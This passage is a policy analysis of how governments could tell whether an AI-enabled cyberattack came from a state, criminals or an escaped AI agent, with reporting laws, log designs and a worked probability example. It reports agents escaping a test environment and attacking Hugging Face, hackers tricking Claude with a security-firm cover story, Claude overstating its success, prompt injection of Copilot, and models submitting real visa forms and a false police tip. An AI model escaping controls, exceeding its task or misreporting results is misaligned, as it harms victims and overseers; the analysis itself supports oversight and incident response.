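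Critics also argue that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation can edit the result. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. It also removed some background about how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every other cut that mattered to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the three investigators did see the unedited material. Similarly, in the MH17 case, a Dutch prosecutor inspected secret American evidence and vouched for the conclusion.

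The investigators' dependence on future access is more worrying than their free use of OpenAI's models. They could hardly have analysed so much material without AI, and the credits were of little use for anything else. But a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next request for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, though they admit that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Supporters of a permanent investigation board want to take decisions about access away from the company.

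Another weakness was that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although it was the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Like Hugging Face, they had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without filters. They found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Checking its work with a second model from another developer would have been useful, and running that model inside OpenAI would have protected the company's secrets.

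#### An inquiry invited by the responsible party

RAND's proposed consortium would have let only the victim request an investigation. In this case OpenAI, the party responsible for the attack, invited the investigators. This gave them evidence that no victim could have provided, but it also let OpenAI control what they examined. A joint invitation from OpenAI and Hugging Face might have preserved access to that evidence while broadening the investigation, since Hugging Face had good reason to ask why nobody had warned it.

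AISI has said it also intends to have METR review its incident. A foreign government would probably want more say in choosing the investigators. If a Chinese company's agents had attacked an American hospital, the US government would be unlikely to accept a report by three researchers whom the company had chosen and whose text it could cut.

METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, 37 days after the companies had found the match, so it could confirm the explanation but not speed it up. An early confirmation that the agents came from a company's test would have required only some transcripts, the agents' original instructions and a few matches with the victim's logs. Investigators could plausibly have examined these during their first two days on site and left the agents' motives for later.

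## AI developers and compute providers as sources of evidence

If an AI agent breaks into a power company, the records that would explain its behaviour probably belong to companies that the attack did not affect. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened to them by comparing records, but only after OpenAI's staff found credentials stolen from Hugging Face. Other developers and compute providers hold similar evidence, but a foreign victim seldom has a quick legal way to obtain it.

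### What each company can see

| | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The intruder's actions on its own machines, and the addresses they came from | The model, its operator and its instructions |
| AI developer | Accounts, payments, prompts, the model's outputs and its tool calls (requests to run a program or open a web page) | Anything on the victim's machines that the agent's tools did not report back |
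| Compute provider | The customer, the machines rented, when they ran and the network traffic | The agent's task, and the contents of encrypted traffic |

The instructions given to the AI are the most useful of these records for recognising an incident with no state behind it. If a transcript shows that an engineer asked an agent to attack a practice network and the agent went on to attack a real power company, the incident was probably an accident. If a customer asked for a ransom note, it was probably a crime. Payment records help to identify the customer but do not show whether a government was behind the incident.

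The account holder may not have given the harmful instruction. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that text hidden in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal its user's private data, a type of attack called prompt injection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, treats the result as an instructed action. It uses the term "control incident" only for significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. Investigators should therefore look for whoever wrote the hidden text after a prompt injection, but a control incident may have no such person behind it.

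Victims also depend on what their suppliers let them record. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that hackers were reading its email by using detailed logs that it paid Microsoft to provide. Customers with the standard service did not have those logs, although Microsoft later gave them more logging.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic detected hackers misusing Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found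 them and warning affected organisations. It published its findings on 13 November but did not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it ran before Anthropic detected it.

The hackers built software that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked like ordinary security work, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It then waited for a person to approve the next stage, which Anthropic estimates happened perhaps four to six times per campaign.

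No victim could have learned most of this from its own logs, which would mainly have shown someone using common, freely available hacking tools. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, and Claude sometimes overstated its success or reported obtaining passwords that did not work. An agent's statement that it has broken into a system is therefore weak evidence until the victim confirms it.

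#### The link to China

Anthropic expressed high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but its report does not explain why. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

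The working hours and the holiday suggest people with office jobs in China, which would fit a private contractor or a disciplined criminal group as well as a ministry. The overlap with earlier hackers is better evidence of a state's role, but Anthropic did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how strong it was.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. They may equally have chosen Claude because it worked well and they expected their cover story to hold. Her objection shows that the choice of model reveals little about who is using it.

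#### The claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work

Anthropic based this figure on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. It did not publish a count of tasks, and the figure depends heavily on what one counts. In its example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the AI's share of the time would be between 86 and 99 per cent. The human share would be much larger if measured by decisions, because people chose the targets and approved each escalation.

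The figure also leaves out the human work of building the software that ran the operation, which Klein called the hardest part. He still thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported outside doubts about the percentage. Anthropic also corrected its online summary, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. There were actually thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

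The approvals matter more for attribution than the percentage does, because they show that people directed the attack. Nobody had to consider whether Claude had escaped from a test.

#### The missing indicators

Critics most often complained that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by CyberScoop, that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited the company for coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

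Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. That was enough to help those partners defend themselves, and publishing everything might have taught other attackers how to avoid detection. But everyone else had to take the accusation on trust. Mandiant had published its indicators with the APT1 report, and Anthropic could at least have released the network addresses once the hackers stopped using them.

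Anthropic now routinely names such groups, much as conventional security firms do. Its September 2026 misuse report covers more than 30 of them.

### Where the records run out

A developer has no records of an attack that uses its model on someone else's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it privately. Hugging Face ran one this way for its own investigation, and an attacker could do the same. The compute provider might still know who rented the machines, but an attacker who owned them would leave no records with the developer or a compute provider.

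Resold access causes a similar problem because the developer sees only the reseller's account and has to ask the reseller, which may be in another country, who the real customer was. Some developers also sell business customers a service under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs.

Spreading an attack across several developers' models would hide it even better. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the activity went on for so long. If the hackers had sent the network scans to one developer's model, the code to another's and the stolen data to a third's, each company would have seen only a short series of plausible requests.

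Privacy law limits what the companies may hand over. US law generally stops firms that store other people's communications from giving the contents directly to a foreign government, unless that country has a special agreement with the US. Without one, foreign police have to make formal requests to the US government, which are slow. Courts have rarely had to decide how far this law covers prompts to an AI model. Another US law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, but in February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

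These privacy rules aren't much of an obstacle when an agent escapes from a developer's own test, because the prompts belong to the company. In that case, embarrassment is the obstacle to disclosure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew about it is also useful to anyone suing or prosecuting the company.

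Hoefer describes two incidents that only the developer could have explained. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip looked like any other message, so the police had no way to tell that it came from an AI test. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

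Anthropic disclosed both incidents itself, which suggests that developers don't always hide their mistakes. But both were fairly minor, and a company whose agent had damaged a foreign power grid would have much more to lose by disclosing it.

### Identifiers, logs and customer checks

Alan Chan and other researchers proposed in 2024 that AI agents should carry identifiers, somewhat like number plates, that would let others find out who is responsible for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, already uses a simple version of this. It signs its requests to websites with a cryptographic key, so a site can check that a visitor is that agent.

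An identifier could also point to a record that lists the company running the agent and an emergency contact. If the power company found an identifier in its logs, it could ask about the agent within minutes. But criminals would leave the identifier out, and an agent using stolen passwords would look like the passwords' owner. The system works better if the agent cannot choose whether to identify itself. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could add the identifier automatically. Even a gateway can fail, though. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an intermediary server that supplied it with software, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

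Logs help when identifiers do not, provided the company keeps them long enough. After the 2023 theft of State Department emails, Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the signing key they used, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

The US agencies' guidance also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with, Hoefer reports. One common method links each entry to the one before it. A program calculates a short fingerprint, h, from each new entry and the previous fingerprint:

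h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

H is a public calculation whose result changes completely if any part of the input changes. Altering entry 1 would therefore change h₂, h₃ and every later fingerprint. A developer that sends the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour cannot rewrite earlier entries unnoticed, but the entries could still have been false or incomplete from the start. The logs also must be stored where the agents cannot reach them, since OpenAI's agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems.

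Compute providers could check their customers much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and keep details such as their names, means of payment and network addresses. These records would help most with open-weight models, whose developers have no such records. A state or a well-organised gang could avoid the checks by renting machines through a front company or from a provider in a country without the rule. An accident is easier to trace, because a careless company has no reason to rent machines under a false name.

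Agreement on who should keep which records is not close. More than 400 people attended a US government workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers and their customers as areas for future work. In September, two members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

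### Comparing records without revealing them

The power company could ask every large developer whether its agents had contacted certain addresses. It might not want to publish those addresses, and the developers would not want to hand over their customers' records. Exchanging hashes of the addresses gives little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses and a computer can quickly hash them all to see which ones match.

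A method called private set intersection avoids this. The power company and a developer would proceed as follows:

1. Both convert the addresses on their lists into numbers, using the same public rule.
2. Each raises its numbers to a secret power, keeps only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number, and sends the results to the other.
3. Each does the same to the numbers it has received, using its own secret power.
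4. They compare the results. An address on both lists gives the same final number, because the order of the two powers makes no difference.

Suppose an address becomes the number 5, the prime is 23 and the two companies' secret powers are 3 and 4. The first company turns 5 into 10, which the second turns into 18. The second company turns 5 into 4, which the first also turns into 18. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can work backwards to the addresses. Google has used a related method since 2019 to warn people that their passwords have appeared in data breaches.

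With this method, two companies in rival countries could look for a match without a neutral team to hold their lists. They would need to leave out popular addresses, which would match by chance, and limit the length of the lists so that neither side could fill its own with guesses. They could use a match only to decide where to look next.

A common reference number for each incident would help with follow-up. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would have NIST collect voluntary reports from companies, researchers and others and link those about the same incident under a single identifier. A victim's report of an unknown agent and a developer's report of a missing one might then be linked, but only if someone noticed that they described the same incident.

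### When a company has to report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" |
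| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, makes the European deadline more precise. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

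Each of these deadlines starts when the company learns a particular fact, which under the EU code is that its model was involved in an incident. OpenAI learned that its model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended, so even the shortest deadline would not have sped up the discovery.

The definitions also leave out many incidents that could alarm a foreign government. California's law covers loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means at least a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. GTG-1002's spying would probably not have qualified, and it is arguable whether the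 attack on Hugging Face would have. The EU's law exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could claim the exemption for an agent that escaped from a laboratory, and the Commission could reply that the agent's attack took place in the real world.

The EU's rule requires an American or Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe to report to an authority outside its own country. But if an American company's agent got into a Chinese or Indian power grid, none of the three laws would require the company, or the government that received its report, to warn the Chinese or Indian government. California may pass reports to the US federal government, which can choose whether to tell another country.

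European cybersecurity law offers a better model. Under the NIS2 directive, a power company must warn its national authority of a significant incident within 24 hours, stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The authority must then inform the other EU countries concerned, where appropriate. A similar rule would require AI developers to report an unexplained loss of control before they knew whom it had harmed.

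The US government is moving towards faster reporting at home. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report incidents and build a way to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. The US agencies' guidance also recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel could help foreign victims sooner than any of the laws, because they could use it without going through either government.

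### An accident board for AI

After the attack on Hugging Face, several proposals called for outsiders to investigate serious AI incidents. In May METR had described 44 incidents in which agents at leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. On 28 July 2026 it set out what an outside investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises as access to the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and ways to search the training data. Investigators would ask whether something in the training had caused the model's behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner.

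METR needed OpenAI's permission to conduct its inquiry at the company. A government board could be harder to refuse, and in November 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed one. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that the bill would also add safeguards for AI agents in the federal government and improve coordination between CISA and technology companies.

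The obvious precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose creation President Biden ordered in 2021 after the SolarWinds hack. It had 15 members, some of whom kept their jobs at companies such as Google. Its reviews were thorough, but the first, of a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, took about five months, and the one that criticised Microsoft took almost eight.

The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Microsoft did so to protect its reputation, but a small AI start-up or a foreign developer could decline. The government could also dismiss the board's members, and did so during a review. Four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the board back, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported.

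The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, avoids some of these weaknesses. It is an independent agency with permanent staff and the power to demand evidence. Manufacturers contribute experts to its investigations, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so they have less to lose by being candid. An AI board with the same powers could demand logs from developers and compute providers before they deleted them. Like air-crash investigators, it could also publish a short preliminary finding, in this case on whether an agent was acting on anyone's instructions, before determining the cause.

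A purely American board would have trouble convincing a foreign government that an American company's agent had acted by accident. International aviation rules deal with a similar problem by letting the countries where a plane was built, registered and operated send representatives to the inquiry. An AI board could offer the same right to the victim's country. Its representative could watch investigators extract the agent's instructions and compare them with the victim's logs, without taking away copies of the model or the developer's other secrets.

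## How soon each arrangement could recognise a no-state incident

Most existing arrangements aim to expose a guilty state, and none was designed to tell a government quickly that no state had attacked it. Most have also dealt with few incidents caused by criminals, accidents or escaped AI agents. The times in the table come from no-state incidents where there are any, and otherwise from accusations against states.

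| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence | Who must consent | What it publishes | Can a rival take part? | Time observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent body (RAND's design) | The victim and any volunteers | The victim and the body's members | Every finding, with technical details | Its companies could join | None, because nobody founded it |
| OPCW investigators | The team, from samples, videos and witnesses | Nobody in Syria after the 2018 vote; elsewhere, the government | A reasoned report | Yes, as an OPCW member without a veto | 8 years 5 months to blame Islamic State for Marea |
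| Joint investigation team | Police in the member countries | Every member | Findings in stages, then evidence at a trial | Only if it joins the team | Almost 4 years to name the Russian brigade in the MH17 case |
| UN contact directory | Each government | The government that receives a request | Nothing | Yes | None made public |
| Joint statement by allies | Intelligence agencies, victims and security firms | Every signatory | A conclusion, sometimes with indicators of compromise | No | 3 days to about 4 years, all against states |
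| Security firms | The firm and its customers | Usually the customer | Detailed evidence in selected cases | Its firms publish their own reports | Days for the attack on Dyn |
| Response teams | Network operators | The operators and both teams | Usually nothing | Yes | No answer after 2 years for Conficker |
| US–China AI channel | The sender's agencies and companies | Both governments | Nothing so far | Yes | None; agreed in September 2026 |
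| AI developers | The developer, the compute provider and the victim | The developer, unless a law compels it | Whatever the developer chooses | No known case | 11 days for Hugging Face; up to 3 days at AISI |

These times are only roughly comparable. Some run until a public statement, which may come long after officials knew the answer, and the OPCW's figure includes years before its team existed. But in each no-state incident that investigators recognised within days, they already held the decisive records or could get them without asking a foreign government.

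That condition will be harder to meet with AI-enabled attacks. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) finds that each party sees only part of such an attack. It considers the lack of evidence about actual misuse a bigger problem than uncertainty about what AI models can do.

### Two attacks that looked like the work of a state

From 1 February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department systems in a case that became known as Solar Sunrise. The United States was sending troops to the Persian Gulf at the time because Iraq was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. The intruders passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq, and officials asked whether Iraq was attacking them (National Security Archive, 2023). John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic cyberattack the Pentagon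 had seen.

On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two teenagers in California. Both confessed and gave information about a third hacker in Israel, according to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive. The third hacker, also a teenager, had been directing them.

Officials therefore took 24 days to be certain, but they had a good idea of the answer earlier. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that "after about the first week" they were convinced it was probably hackers. They could not be sure because part of the trail led overseas. Hamre said this in March, after learning about the teenagers, so hindsight may have made the early judgment sound firmer than it was.

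Getting the records took some of the time. Harvard University, whose systems the intruders had reached, handed over its logs on 13 February. Eleven days later the FBI was still asking users there to consent to a full copy of the university's computers. The investigators also needed a court order to intercept the intruders' traffic. They could get one because two of the three hackers were in California, but American courts could not have helped if all three had been in Iraq.

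The second case was a flood of internet traffic on 21 October 2016 that overwhelmed Dyn, an American company that helps computers find websites. Twitter, Netflix and PayPal were hard to reach for hours. The US government had accused Russia of the DNC hack two weeks earlier, and the presidential election was less than three weeks away. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reported that experts feared a state-sponsored group wanted to cripple communications before the vote.

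SecurityWeek reported that a hacker called The Jester blamed Russia, WikiLeaks suggested that its supporters were responsible, and a group called New World Hackers claimed the attack for itself. The security firm Flashpoint disagreed with all of them and judged with moderate confidence that amateurs from an online hacking forum were to blame, partly because the attackers had used the same infrastructure against a video game company.

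On 25 October, four days after the attack, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said that a non-state actor appeared "preliminarily" to be responsible. *Non-state actor likely behind US cyber attack* (2016) reported that he would not call this definitive, but his preliminary assessment was right. According to the US Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, a minor and several others had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The guilty plea came four years after the attack, which is far too long for a government to wait for a court to confirm Clapper's answer.

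The malware was little help in identifying the attackers. They had used a version of Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected cameras and similar devices. According to PBS, one leading expert thought a state might have created Mirai, but three young men competing in the business of running Minecraft game servers had written it. The US Department of Justice has described how one of them posted the code on a criminal forum that autumn, and others then used it in their own attacks. Flashpoint's clue about the video game company was much more useful, because a state trying to disrupt an election had little reason to attack such a company.

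Solar Sunrise and Dyn show that an alarming target and a tense political moment can make teenagers look like a hostile government. Both cases are well known because the suspicion was wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments wrongly suspect a state.

### RAND's exercises

A RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency examined what officials do before they have an answer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, held over two months from spring 2025 with different participants. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president in a national security crisis.

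In the first part of the exercise, a huge cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories and other systems around the world.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The United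 States could hardly mobilise against China while also seeking its close cooperation.

Waiting for an answer was also risky. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They did identify some "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications
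- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised
- prepare to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

The power company's government could do the equivalent by disconnecting the substations from outside networks and running them by hand. This would not provoke the neighbouring state, and it would give investigators more time.

Smith and colleagues drew several recommendations from the discussions, including a way to analyse AI models rapidly, perhaps in partnership with AI developers. Players also wanted reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI that both sides would already have used before a crisis. Other recommendations, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care, would help a country survive the attack but not explain it.

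The exercise is better evidence of why officials want fast attribution than of how to achieve it. The organisers supplied the correct answer after a fictional week, whereas OpenAI and Hugging Face needed 11 days in a much simpler case. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one run included only one current or former official. All the participants played Americans, so the exercise did not test whether a Chinese government under suspicion would have responded to US contact. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs a way to attribute the attack quickly, to see whether it changes their decisions.

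*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND Europe exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the scenario, the government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake.

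Players still spent time debating what they were facing, because they had not agreed beforehand when such attacks would become a national crisis. They also depended on what the developer chose to share. Shamir and colleagues report that players saw public funding and government contracts as leverage for getting more information. They lost that leverage in the second part of the exercise, when an open-weight model with the same abilities appeared.

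The European players also discussed whether to keep intelligence about the attacks among trusted allies or share it more widely, including with potential adversaries. A NATO exercise reported by The Record covers only the first option. Participants must pool intelligence with allies to work out whether an incident is an accident, a crime or a state's deniable campaign. That is good training for an attack on several allies, but the records of an escaped AI agent might be in the country they suspect.

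### How much each kind of evidence should change a government's mind

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a government could weigh different kinds of evidence. The power company's government initially assigns an 80 per cent probability to the rival state being responsible, 17 per cent to criminals and 3 per cent to an escaped AI agent.

Investigators then notice that the intruder works at machine speed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, averaged almost three actions a minute for four and a half days. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). An escaped agent would almost certainly work this way, but states and criminals also use AI. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of seeing such activity if a state is responsible, 0.4 if criminals are and 1 if an AI agent has escaped. These chances are called likelihoods. To update the estimate for AI, the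 government multiplies the starting chance by the likelihood and divides by the total for all three explanations:

(0.03 × 1) ÷ (0.80 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 1) ≈ 0.06

Each of the last three rows in the table starts from the result in the machine-speed row and adds one more piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihoods (state, criminals, AI) | State | Criminals | Escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
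| Starting estimate | – | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Machine-speed activity | 0.5, 0.4, 1 | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| The rival's denial | 0.95, 1, 1 | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Logs from the rival that the victim can check | 0.1, 1, 1 | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| A developer's matching records | 0.001, 0.001, 0.5 | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |

The denial changes almost nothing, because a guilty government would probably issue one too. Logs are more persuasive because a guilty government would find it hard to produce records that match the victim's. The example assumes it would succeed one time in ten. With a 29 per cent probability of guilt, the rival is still a serious suspect, but a government that had been preparing to retaliate would have a strong reason to wait.

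The developer's records are conclusive only if they include the agent's instructions. Anthropic's records for GTG-1002 also matched real intrusions, but they showed that people were directing the attack. The 0.5 in the last row accounts for cases in which an escaped agent's developer has lost the logs or fails to find the match.

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true. A gang hired by a ministry counts as the state, and so does a ministry that rents a commercial agent. The calculation also treats each new piece of evidence as independent of the intruder's speed.

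Other inputs give different results:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| A guilty government could fake the logs half the time | State still 67% after the logs |
| The starting estimate is 50% state, 40% criminals and 10% AI | State 9% after the logs |
| AI starts at 0.3%, with the difference added to the state | AI 76% after the developer's records |
| A false match is ten times as likely | AI 76% after the developer's records |
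| The developer searches and finds nothing | AI falls from 6% to 3% |

Machine speed may soon be useless as a clue. The Paris Peace Forum says that for most purposes policymakers can now assume that attackers use AI. If all three kinds of actor are about equally likely to work at machine speed, seeing it barely changes the starting estimate. The denial is weak evidence under any reasonable assumptions, but the value of the logs depends heavily on how easily the rival could fake them.

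### Evidence within hours, days or years

In the first hours, a government usually has only the victim's own evidence. That can be enough, as when Norsk Hydro recognised ransomware on the first day. But a ransom demand does not rule out a state, since NotPetya displayed one and came from Russia's military. An operator that notices its own agent misbehaving can recognise a no-state incident just as quickly, as AISI did once its alert sounded.

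Response teams could exchange checkable logs within hours if the operators still have them and the rival's team is willing to reply. Nobody has published a case in which rival states did this in a crisis. The US–China AI channel, which the Associated Press reported in September, could carry the same evidence once it is working. An older US–China defence line would be too slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. On the first day, a government is therefore most likely to have a denial, the least useful item in the example.

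Security firms and AI developers can provide better evidence within days. Flashpoint did so after the attack on Dyn, and OpenAI and Hugging Face found a match on the day they compared credentials. A victim could get such a comparison sooner by asking every large developer to search its records as soon as it suspects an AI agent. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the agent might have run on an open-weight model.

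Joint investigation teams, the OPCW and the courts have usually taken years, but they can correct or confirm an early finding. Allied governments would rarely be watching an unknown gang from the start, though they could later name one in a joint statement. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* notes that attributions now extend to criminal groups that threaten critical infrastructure for money.

A government could pursue several of these sources at once. It could send requests to the rival's response team and the AI developers on the first morning, hire a security firm, and take the no-regret steps from RAND's exercise while it waited. The requests would take little effort. Their main drawback is that a guilty rival would learn that somebody had noticed the attack.

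### A no-state finding as an alibi

A guilty government would want investigators to conclude that criminals or a runaway AI agent were responsible. China has already used this defence for the hacking group Volt Typhoon, first in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), an April report by its virus response centre. That October, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further and called the hackers "in fact an international ransomware group".

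The claim relied partly on research into the Dark Power ransomware gang by ThreatMon, an American security company. ThreatMon responded that the Chinese centre had completely mischaracterised changes to its report, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, three months after the centre's report, the security firms SentinelOne and Recorded Future found that suspected Chinese spies were disguising some of their operations as ransomware. If the firms are right, a state planted some of the evidence that points to criminals.

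An AI agent could provide an even better alibi. A government could order an attack through a company it controls, then have the company announce that an agent had escaped from a test. The matching credentials that convinced OpenAI and Hugging Face would not expose the lie, because a state attacker would also have the stolen credentials. A match shows whose agent it was, but to establish whether anyone ordered the attack, the victim would need the agent's instructions, which it cannot check against its own logs.

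Suppose the developer in the example is in the rival state, and a guilty government could make it produce convincing false records one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. The same records would then leave a 73 per cent chance that the state was responsible and a 27 per cent chance that an escaped agent was. The state would remain the leading suspect unless the chance of such a forgery was below about 4 per cent.

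Records held abroad, such as a foreign compute provider's, would reduce that chance. A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything would also help, because it is harder to explain as an excuse, though a cunning attacker could send one.

Investigators can also limit the damage by keeping their findings narrow. They could announce that the agent belonged to a particular company and that they had so far found no sign of a government's instructions, without declaring the government innocent. Clapper was similarly cautious about Dyn and could have changed his assessment without retracting anything.

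Even a true no-state finding does not end a government's legal responsibility. According to Chen and colleagues, the conduct of private parties that exercise delegated government powers can count as the state's. A government that accepts the duty of due diligence is also bound by that duty. A government that blames an escaped agent can therefore expect requests to shut the agent down, preserve its records and let an outside expert examine them. Agreeing would give the victim evidence that a denial could not provide, and refusing would make the government's explanation less believable.
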